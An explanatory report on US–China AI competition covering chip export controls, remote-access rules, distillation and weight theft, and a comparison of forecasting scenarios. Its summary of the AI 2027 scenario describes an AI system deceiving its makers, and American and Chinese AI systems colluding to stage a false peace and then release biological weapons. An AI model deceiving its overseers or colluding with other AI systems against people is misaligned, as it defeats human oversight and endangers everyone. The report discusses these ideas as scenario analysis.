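# Forecasting the US–China AI competition: how analysts assess chip controls and action against model theft

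## What are chip controls and model-theft enforcement meant to do?

The United States and China develop most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models, and since October 2022 the US government has used export law to slow China's AI progress. Its chip controls limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. In 2026 the government also began to act against Chinese developers who train their AI on the outputs of American models, a practice that US companies call theft. Analysts forecast how both measures affect the gap between American and Chinese AI. Their forecasts depend on assumptions about what the rules restrict and what officials want them to achieve, and both the restrictions and the aims have changed several times.

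### What compute does

The AI models behind chatbots consist mainly of numbers called weights or parameters, sometimes more than a trillion. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who has them and enough chips can then run the model. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others, including many leading Chinese developers, publish them. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that developers elsewhere can then run these open-weight models on their own machines and adapt them. They do not necessarily get the training data.

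Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips that do many multiplications at once, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The largest single use is often pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights until it predicts an enormous body of text well. This gives the model its general ability and occupies tens of thousands of connected chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer shapes particular skills, for instance by showing the model good answers or letting it practise on tasks that a computer can grade.

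Everyday use of a model, which engineers call inference, also takes compute for every answer, and more when the model reasons at length first. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access to its service, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

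In distillation, a developer saves training effort by putting many questions to a stronger model and training its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is unauthorised when the stronger model belongs to another company whose terms forbid it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, that action against distillation would affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than limits on rented computing power would, because it affects the post-training of intermediate releases. He said the limits would constrain the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

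Governments focus on compute because they can stop chips at a border, whereas research ideas spread through published papers and China has plenty of data, engineers and factories. A handful of companies make the advanced chips. *Beyond Chips*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, reports that chips from US firms made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67 percent. The United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment. US officials had also followed research on "scaling laws", the observation that models improve predictably with larger training runs. If that pattern holds, a country without enough chips will fall behind. AI Frontiers traces the 2022 controls' focus on AI to this research.

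### Chips, equipment, memory and remote access

BIS defines advanced chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip since 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), the strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area) is at least 5.92. The density test is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. A less strict category covers chips somewhat below these thresholds.

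Most such chips are made in Taiwan. The US can restrict their export through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology.

Equipment controls work on a longer timescale, since they limit how many chips China can make for itself. The critical machine is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tool, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML builds it, at over $100 million apiece. According to AI Frontiers, the US government began urging the Netherlands in 2018 to withhold the tool from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which would otherwise have received its first one in 2019.

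High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. Without it, an AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. HBM is therefore a separate bottleneck for Chinese firms, which need it even if they can make good processors. According to AI Frontiers, most of the HBM that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, paired with its processors in mid-2025 came from abroad, and some of it was smuggled.

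With remote access, a Chinese company rents time on chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and uses them over the internet, so no chips are shipped to China. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the customer receives no hardware, software or technology, which is why export law, written for things that cross borders, was hard to apply.

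### The rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Japan and the Netherlands soon imposed similar limits on equipment. The 2022 chip threshold depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data with one another, so Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections.

BIS closed that route on 17 October 2023. It replaced connection speed with performance density as a criterion and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop resale through third parties, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. It also required licences for chips going to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 and density of about 2.9 were just under the new thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. The same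 pattern has recurred since, with BIS setting a threshold and the seller designing a product below it.

In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory to its chip controls and extended them to more foreign-made equipment (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*, 2024). In January 2025, it set stricter checks for chip factories and packaging firms (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). According to AI Frontiers, a shell company working with Huawei had obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by 2024.

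The Biden administration's last large step, also in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sorted countries into three tiers, capped the number of chips some of them could buy, and introduced the first controls on model weights, which covered certain advanced models whose weights had not been published. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The older controls on China stayed in place. BIS also warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

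US policy on chip sales to China tightened and then loosened during 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, which halted sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, between six and seven times that of the H20.

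BIS put the H200 decision into a rule on 15 January 2026, and now reviews such licences case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Under BIS (2026), the exporter must certify that American buyers have enough supply and that production for China takes no factory capacity away from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own users. The rule also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. A 2025 forecast that assumed a ban on everything above the H20 therefore relies on a rule that is no longer in force.

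Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), a law firm's note on BIS guidance, confirms that advanced chips still require a licence when bound for any company with a Chinese parent, anywhere outside the United States.

Chinese companies could still rent computing time. In October 2023 BIS had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it had not said whether selling such an entity computing time counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the top importers of AI chips. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google.

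BIS restricted the renting of advanced chips in a rule released on 15 November 2026 and in force since 19 November. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that gives "a significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million in one data centre or several linked ones. That equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, or some 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands that a frontier training run uses. (US documents now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write AI, following an executive order.) A data centre's owner must also obtain a licence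 if it later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, even though the chips arrived legally.

The same rule has several other parts:

- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.
- Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, stays outside the remote-access control.
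- BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, and with it the control on model weights, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.

Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS guidance of 1 December 2026 gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, with applications reviewed case by case. According to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, operators must hold the licence by that date, and an application is not enough. The firm also finds the text unclear on whether the 12 million threshold applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, which could decide whether the rule covers a small tenant in a large building.

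The rule on remote access to GPUs has a weaker legal basis than the older controls. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rented compute, but it had earlier advised companies that providing computational capacity as a service was not subject to export regulations. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also lobbied for a new statute to give it that power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from a law firm with clients in the industry, calls the claims about past deployments contestable. A data-centre operator could use this history in court. BIS also did not write the rule it issued. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split inside the government. How strictly BIS will grant or refuse licences is therefore uncertain for any forecast that reaches into 2027.

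### Bills before Congress

Presidents can loosen or tighten BIS rules without a vote in Congress, as happened in 2025. Four bills would write parts of the controls into statute. The American Action Forum says all four have broad support in both parties, and some lawmakers hoped to attach provisions to the annual defence bill. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from a commerce promotion centre in Shenzhen, reported the House Foreign Affairs Committee's vote on the MATCH Act in its 27 April 2026 issue.

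| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit authority over remote and cloud access to restricted chips | The House passed it in January 2026; WilmerHale still called it "proposed" on 18 November | VOA, WilmerHale |
| Chip Security Act | Require tracking and safeguards for advanced chips, and reports from chip companies on suspected misuse | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it | American Action Forum |
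| MATCH Act | Stop restricted firms from buying chipmaking equipment through subsidiaries, and press allies to adopt the same limits | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April 2026 | 深圳市商务发展促进中心 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Fix limits on the most advanced chips in law, and make the government verify that recipients do not support military or surveillance work | Under consideration in Congress | American Action Forum |

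The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors of any bill that has not become law by then have to start again.

### China's own draft controls

Beijing has also begun to restrict its own technology exports. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. They include the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is that large. "Important data" means, broadly, information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

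The ministry gave its reasons in a Q&A, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Officials want to keep dangerous capabilities, such as automatically writing malicious code, away from hostile groups, but say they still encourage open publication. Exporters who release AI technology as open source would receive automatic licences, and selling access over the internet would not require a licence. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would count as an export.

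The list was still a draft when comments closed on 15 November, but since 16 October exporters have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies before it happens. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no precedent for such interim registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue. The scope of the registration requirement was still unsettled five weeks after publication, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

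### Three acts that people call model theft

Stealing weights means copying the finished model, by breaking into a developer's systems or with an employee's help. The thief skips training and needs only enough chips to run the model. This is clearly a crime in the United States. Breaking in violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and weights that a company guards as a secret qualify for protection under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. That act punishes trade secret theft, with heavier penalties when the thief acts for a foreign government.

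Insiders can also take knowledge other than the model itself, such as chip designs, training recipes or software. The Economic Espionage Act covers this too. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets under the Act for copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

The law on unauthorised distillation is in dispute. The developer of a weaker model sends questions to a stronger one through ordinary accounts and keeps the answers, without breaking into any system. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had detected and disrupted such efforts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI reported that it had stopped an attempt to extract protected reasoning, the working a model does before it answers, and linked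 part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation.

Distilling against a company's terms of service is a breach of contract, which is a civil matter. A prosecutor would need more to make it a crime, such as accounts opened under false names, or evidence that the hidden reasoning is a trade secret and that the customer obtained it by deception. The defence also has good arguments. The company sold the answers to the customer, so they are hardly secret, and US copyright law does not protect text that no human wrote. American developers have also trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Calling distillation "theft" takes a side in this argument, and the companies that use the word lose revenue to the cheaper models that result.

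In 2026, the administration briefly placed AI models themselves under export control. The American Action Forum reports that it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing their ability to attack computer systems and a reported way to bypass their safeguards. The Commerce Department soon withdrew the order, according to the 6 July 2026 issue of the Shenzhen bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*, published by 深圳市商务发展促进中心.

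### What officials want from the controls

The stated aim in 2022 and 2023 was military. BIS described the rules as restricting China's ability to buy and make advanced chips "critical for military advantage", and the heading of BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* refers to China's military modernisation. By December 2024 the aim had broadened. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) still refers to weapons, but Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarises the purpose as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. With its November 2026 rule, BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips at all, arguing that such models could support weapons development,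 espionage and cyberattacks. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed that rule as protecting American leadership in a race.

These aims need different tests. An army that wants to analyse satellite images or find software flaws may find a model a year behind the best good enough, and it can download one for free. Controls that set Chinese laboratories back a year at the frontier could therefore still fail to deny the Chinese military useful AI. If the purpose is to keep Chinese developers from training frontier models, the test is whether they can assemble enough chips for the largest pretraining runs. If it is to maintain a general lead, the test is the size of the gap between US and Chinese models, and the policy may succeed even while Chinese models improve quickly. Action against distillation and theft serves mainly the last two purposes. Chip controls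 make it expensive to build a strong model independently, and developers can avoid part of that expense by copying someone else's model.

The United States also has a commercial aim that conflicts with restricting chip sales. In November 2026 BIS repeated that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology, and the H200 rule lets Nvidia earn money in China. Each H200 sold there advances that goal but also adds to the compute of the companies that the other rules are meant to constrain. The American Action Forum argues that policymakers should expect controls to slow China at most. It points to the Western export controls of the Cold War, which delayed the Soviet bloc but did not stop it from acquiring technology.

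Whether the controls have worked depends on which aim they are judged by. In July 2025 AI Frontiers found that they had succeeded in holding back Chinese chipmaking and in keeping Chinese companies out of the market for data centres abroad, but had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. The answer also depends on when the effects are measured. Chan expects the remote-access rule to widen the gap with the leading American models in the near term, but also to push Chinese developers onto domestic chips that Washington cannot cut off.

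## What do the main scenarios say, and what must be true for each?

Kyle Chan's forecast for the remote-access rule is a prediction, but much of the best-known writing on the subject consists of scenarios, which describe what would follow from stated assumptions. Some scenarios reach people in power, including Vice President Vance, who has read *AI 2027*, a story about a race to build AI smarter than humans, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who presented its sequel in a video.

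### Scenarios, predictions and conditional forecasts

A prediction is a claim about what will happen that anyone can check once the date has passed, such as "At the end of 2028 the best Chinese model will be less than six months behind the best American one." A forecaster can attach a probability to it. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some event or policy occurs, such as a 40 percent chance that the gap will be under six months if BIS stops licensing Nvidia's H200 for China. Comparing conditional forecasts with and without the policy gives an estimate of its effect.

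A scenario need not come with a probability. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes scenarios as a tool for exploring uncertainty and says they "are not predictions". The writer chooses assumptions and works out what would follow from them. A scenario can therefore be useful even if it never comes true, but it fails if its assumptions contradict one another or its steps do not follow.

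Forecasts with more than one scenario need a branching point, the event or fact at which the scenarios diverge. One way to find it is to list many uncertain factors and combine them. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, starts with 25 factors and keeps nine that matter to policymakers and do not largely cause one another. It turns each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, or whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.

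Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten groups. After criticism from outside experts, it published five scenarios.

The UK's Government Office for Science used a similar method in *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. It combined six "critical uncertainties" into five scenarios and deliberately left out policy intervention so that officials can test their own policies against each one. In one scenario, the US controls access to the most advanced systems and China is close behind. The resulting arms race pushes safety aside, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

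The other way to build scenarios is to branch on a single decision, which makes a clearer story. The most widely discussed scenarios of the US–China competition do this.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, dated 14 May 2026, describes two scenarios for "global AI leadership", and which one occurs depends on American policy. Anthropic sells AI models and competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips and American models it wants to restrict, so the measures it asks for would protect its revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly supported export controls.

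Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- Intelligence: which country develops the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption: which country puts AI to best use in its companies and public services.
- Global distribution: whose chips, data centres and models the rest of the world runs on.
- Resilience: which country stays politically stable through the economic upheaval.

It ranks intelligence first and says little about resilience. It concedes that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply abroad.

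Both scenarios assume that "transformative" AI, which Anthropic likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, has arrived by 2028. They differ in what policymakers did in 2026.

In the first scenario, Washington has closed the gaps in chip controls, funded enforcement and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When a US company releases a much better model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell little outside a narrow group of autocracies. Anthropic expects such a lead to reinforce itself, since a strong leader attracts allies and researchers. It also expects the lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

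In the second scenario, policymakers have left the gaps open or loosened the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing has spread them quickly through the economy and the armed forces, and its hackers have gained more access to critical infrastructure in the US and elsewhere. Huawei and Alibaba have built data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries. According to Anthropic, China could do this despite its chip shortage because American chips, bought under licence, smuggled in or rented abroad, would meet demand at home and free its own older chips for export.

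Anthropic asks the US to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese use of data centres abroad, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and raise enforcement budgets. It wants Congress to make clear that unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers without permission, is illegal. It also wants the government to make it easier for American laboratories to share information about distillation, and the administration to keep promoting exports of American AI. Anthropic says chip controls would hamper distillation too, because a laboratory needs a minimum amount of compute to do it.

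Since May, the US has moved towards the first scenario in one respect, with the November rule on remote access. But it has kept the January rule that lets Nvidia apply to sell the H200 to China, and that rule fits the second scenario.

Anthropic gives neither scenario a probability and writes only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible". If the scenarios are read as conditional forecasts and "a few months" means three, policy adds roughly 9 to 21 months to the lead. The upper end would require Chinese progress to slow sharply relative to American progress. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". Suppose it was six months, meaning that Chinese models could do what American models had done six months earlier. The lead would reach 12 months two years later if Chinese developers made 18 months' worth of American progress in that time, which is three-quarters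 of the American pace. It would reach 24 months only if they made six months' worth, a quarter of the American pace.

Anthropic explains such a slowdown by arguing that an advantage in compute compounds, because more compute allows more experiments, experiments produce better algorithms, and strong models increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic does not estimate how strong this effect is, so the paper gives no calculation that leads to 12 or 24 months.

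### *AI 2027* and its sequel

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. The AI Futures Project, which includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025 after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The group worries most about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and would prefer the two countries to stop racing.

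In the AI 2027 scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. It gets this compute by smuggling chips, buying older ones and making its own, which are about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The Chinese leadership then merges the country's AI research into one effort, with a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

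In AI 2027, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms, in February 2027. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers, take roughly 4 percent of the three-terabyte weights file from each, and finish in under two hours.

Stealing the model does not let China catch up permanently, because DeepCent lacks the chips to make full use of it. By August 2027 China has 10 percent of the world's compute, compared with 20 percent for OpenBrain alone and 70 percent for all American companies. DeepCent is two months behind, but its AI speeds up research only tenfold, while OpenBrain's speeds it up 25-fold.

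The scenario branches in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to keep using OpenBrain's newest system, which has shown signs of deceiving its makers. The vote is unrelated to chip controls.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, partly because DeepCent is so close behind. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the US President refuses. The American and Chinese AI systems later arrange a false peace between the two countries, and in 2030 their joint successor releases biological weapons against humanity.

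The other ending of *AI 2027* starts with a 6–4 vote to slow down, and OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. The President then forces five rival American companies to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent, which is five times China's share. Diplomats discuss a treaty in December 2027 but agree on nothing. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with AI that speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for China's DeepCent. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

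In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the team defends its assumption that China stays three to six months behind through 2028. It estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15 percent and the rest of the world 10 percent, and expects little change through 2027. The argument has three steps:

- Chinese companies pay about 60 percent more for compute than they would without sanctions, and they spend about a quarter as much on chips as American companies do. Together these figures mean that they add compute at about 16 percent of the American rate, close to the 20 percent ratio of the existing stocks.
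- No American company has much more than 15 percent of the world's compute. A Chinese national project that pooled 10 percentage points of China's 15 would therefore be only modestly smaller than its largest rival, which the team expects to have 15 to 20 percent.
- Extra talent would not make up the difference. In the team's model, a thousandfold increase in top-level researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

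These shares differ slightly from those in the story, where China's share falls to 12 and then 10 percent. The essay also contains something close to a conditional forecast. If enforcement stays as weak as in 2025, the team expects a slight American lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it expects a strong lead that lasts to 2035 and beyond. The team acknowledges that China will be in a strong position if the decisive acceleration in AI comes only in the 2030s.

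In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a sequel, *AI 2040*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every mental task, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the team's call for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries.

Anthropic and the AI Futures Project agree that a close race makes developers less careful. Anthropic wants to lengthen the American lead and then talk to Beijing from a position of strength, whereas the AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, centres on a US–China agreement. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out in his ChinAI newsletter (*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*) that tighter chip controls could make such an agreement harder to reach.

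### Outlooks that start from other assumptions

Some analysts build their scenarios around the speed of AI progress. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser when the chip controls began, and Tal Feldman asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for a long period. If it accelerates, they argued, the US should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them.

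Brookings' commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (26 February 2026) argues that AI progress has levelled off, so a delay of a few years would give no decisive advantage. In its view, strict controls would only shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese chips. It therefore favours the decision to license the H200.

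The claim that AI progress had plateaued soon became untenable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. The argument for looser controls does not depend on a plateau, however. It requires only that no single breakthrough gives the country that makes it a permanent advantage, which can be true even if AI improves very quickly.

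Barath Harithas treats compute as the deciding factor in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, his paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the largest American training runs. He judged that China could already do this for runs of 100,000 chips, and probably for runs of 500,000 or more, despite having about a third as many AI chips as the US. But he expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030. At that scale, a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips would no longer be enough unless China found a different technical route.

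The two compute-based outlooks therefore differ on whether China's position will improve by 2030. Harithas expects China to keep up now but fall behind by 2030, because the number of chips needed to train a frontier model will grow faster than China can acquire them. The AI Futures Project expects China to be behind now but close the gap by 2030 if enforcement stays weak, because China's own chip production will grow. Which outlook is right depends on whether training requirements or China's chip production grows faster.

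Other analysts doubt that the US can set the pace. In Brookings' essay collection *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Ryan Hass expects the two countries to develop AI side by side, with neither gaining a decisive edge. He cites the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9.3 percent in 2024 to 1.7 percent by February 2025. He also believes that the controls accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. However, a percentage gap on a test is hard to convert into a lead in months, and the gap could have widened since early 2025.

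Chinese authors tend to treat AI as one part of a longer rivalry. *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Yan, 2026) forecasts intense but managed competition up to 2035, with a lower risk of direct war and a growing contest over cyberspace, digital technology and AI. It gives a single forecast with no alternative scenarios. Yan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored his own earlier predictions, which ran to 2023, as 82.3 percent accurate.

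In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng argues that third countries may decide the competition and urges China to win them over with open-source technology and low prices. This is close to what Anthropic fears in its second scenario. Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong argues that energy supply and industrial use could eventually erode the American lead (Chow, *US AI dominance vulnerable to China amid long-term ‘structural challenges’, scholar says*). If Di and Li are right, China could gain commercially and diplomatically while its best models remain months behind.

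### The premises behind the case for controls

The argument that chip controls and action against distillation will change the course of the competition rests on a chain of four premises:

1. US policy changes how much compute Chinese developers have and how much they can learn from American models, even after smuggling, rented chips and Chinese-made chips have made up part of the loss.
2. That change in access lengthens the lag between Chinese and American models.
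3. A longer lag changes military, commercial or diplomatic outcomes.
4. Those outcomes come before China can make enough good chips of its own.

Anthropic's first scenario requires all four premises. The AI Futures Project also accepts them, but only for a short period around 2027 and 2028. Hass disputes the second, and the Brookings commentary of February 2026 disputes the fourth because it forecasts no decisive outcome soon.

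Ding mainly criticizes the third premise. Anthropic writes that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so more through communication, transport and logistics than through new weapons. He also disputes Anthropic's assumption that China would adopt AI faster than the US, noting that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. He argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the benefits of the controls shrink and their side effects, such as a stronger Chinese chip industry, matter more.

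The Firefox example suggests that the value of a lead depends on how the model is used. A team looking for software flaws can make good use of a better model within weeks, because it already has the code and can check the results. Reorganising an army's supply system takes much longer. A 12-month lead could therefore matter a great deal in cyberattack and defence but very little in logistics.

Ding is less convincing on timing. He mocks Anthropic for always placing transformative AI about two years away, and Amodei's date did move from 2026–2027 to 2028. But AI models improved quickly over the same period, and predicting something a year or two too early is a different error from predicting something that never happens.

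The table sets the main scenarios and outlooks side by side. None of them gives a probability for its outcomes.

| Source | Branching point | Numbers given | Probability given | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether US policymakers act in 2026 | US lead of 12–24 months, or of a few months | None | Successful localisation; slow AI progress |
| *AI 2027* | Whether OpenBrain keeps using a deceptive model | China has 12%, then 10% of world compute; lag of six months, then two | None for either ending; 2027 was the authors' most likely year for human-level AI | Slow AI progress; war over Taiwan |
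| Brookings, February 2026 | Whether superintelligence is near | None for the lag | None | Fast progress that stops short of superintelligence |
| CSIS | Whether China can gather enough chips in one place | 14.3 million AI chips in the US and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025; millions per model by 2030 | None | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, in its count |
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no questions | US lead of more or less than one year | None, on purpose | Intense state rivalry without automated AI research |

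### Weaknesses of the form

Anthropic's two scenarios tie strict policy to a long American lead and lax policy to a short one, but the opposite combinations are also possible. The lead could be short even under strict controls if Chinese developers find more efficient methods or if BIS cannot enforce its rules. It could be long even under lax controls, because American companies also have far more money. Anthropic itself writes that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to compete.

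Strict controls could also work until 2028 and then fail because they pushed China to build its own supply of chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programmes began before the controls and have so far done little to close the gap. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This is a good reply for the next two years, but Anthropic's scenario ends in 2028. It therefore leaves out any drawback that appears in the 2030s, when the AI Futures Project expects China to be able to make significant numbers of its own chips.

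A war over Taiwan would upset every estimate of US and Chinese compute. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, an alternative to *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which the chipmaker TSMC is destroyed. New factories would take more than four years to build, and neither country could scale up its training runs much in the meantime.

Each added detail makes a scenario less probable but often more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though its event could happen only if the first group's event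 also happened.

The 25 servers and the two-hour deadline also make the theft of Agent-2 easy to imagine, but that exact operation is less probable than the broader claim that China steals the weights of a leading American model by the end of 2027. The case for controls likewise depends on four premises all being true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent.

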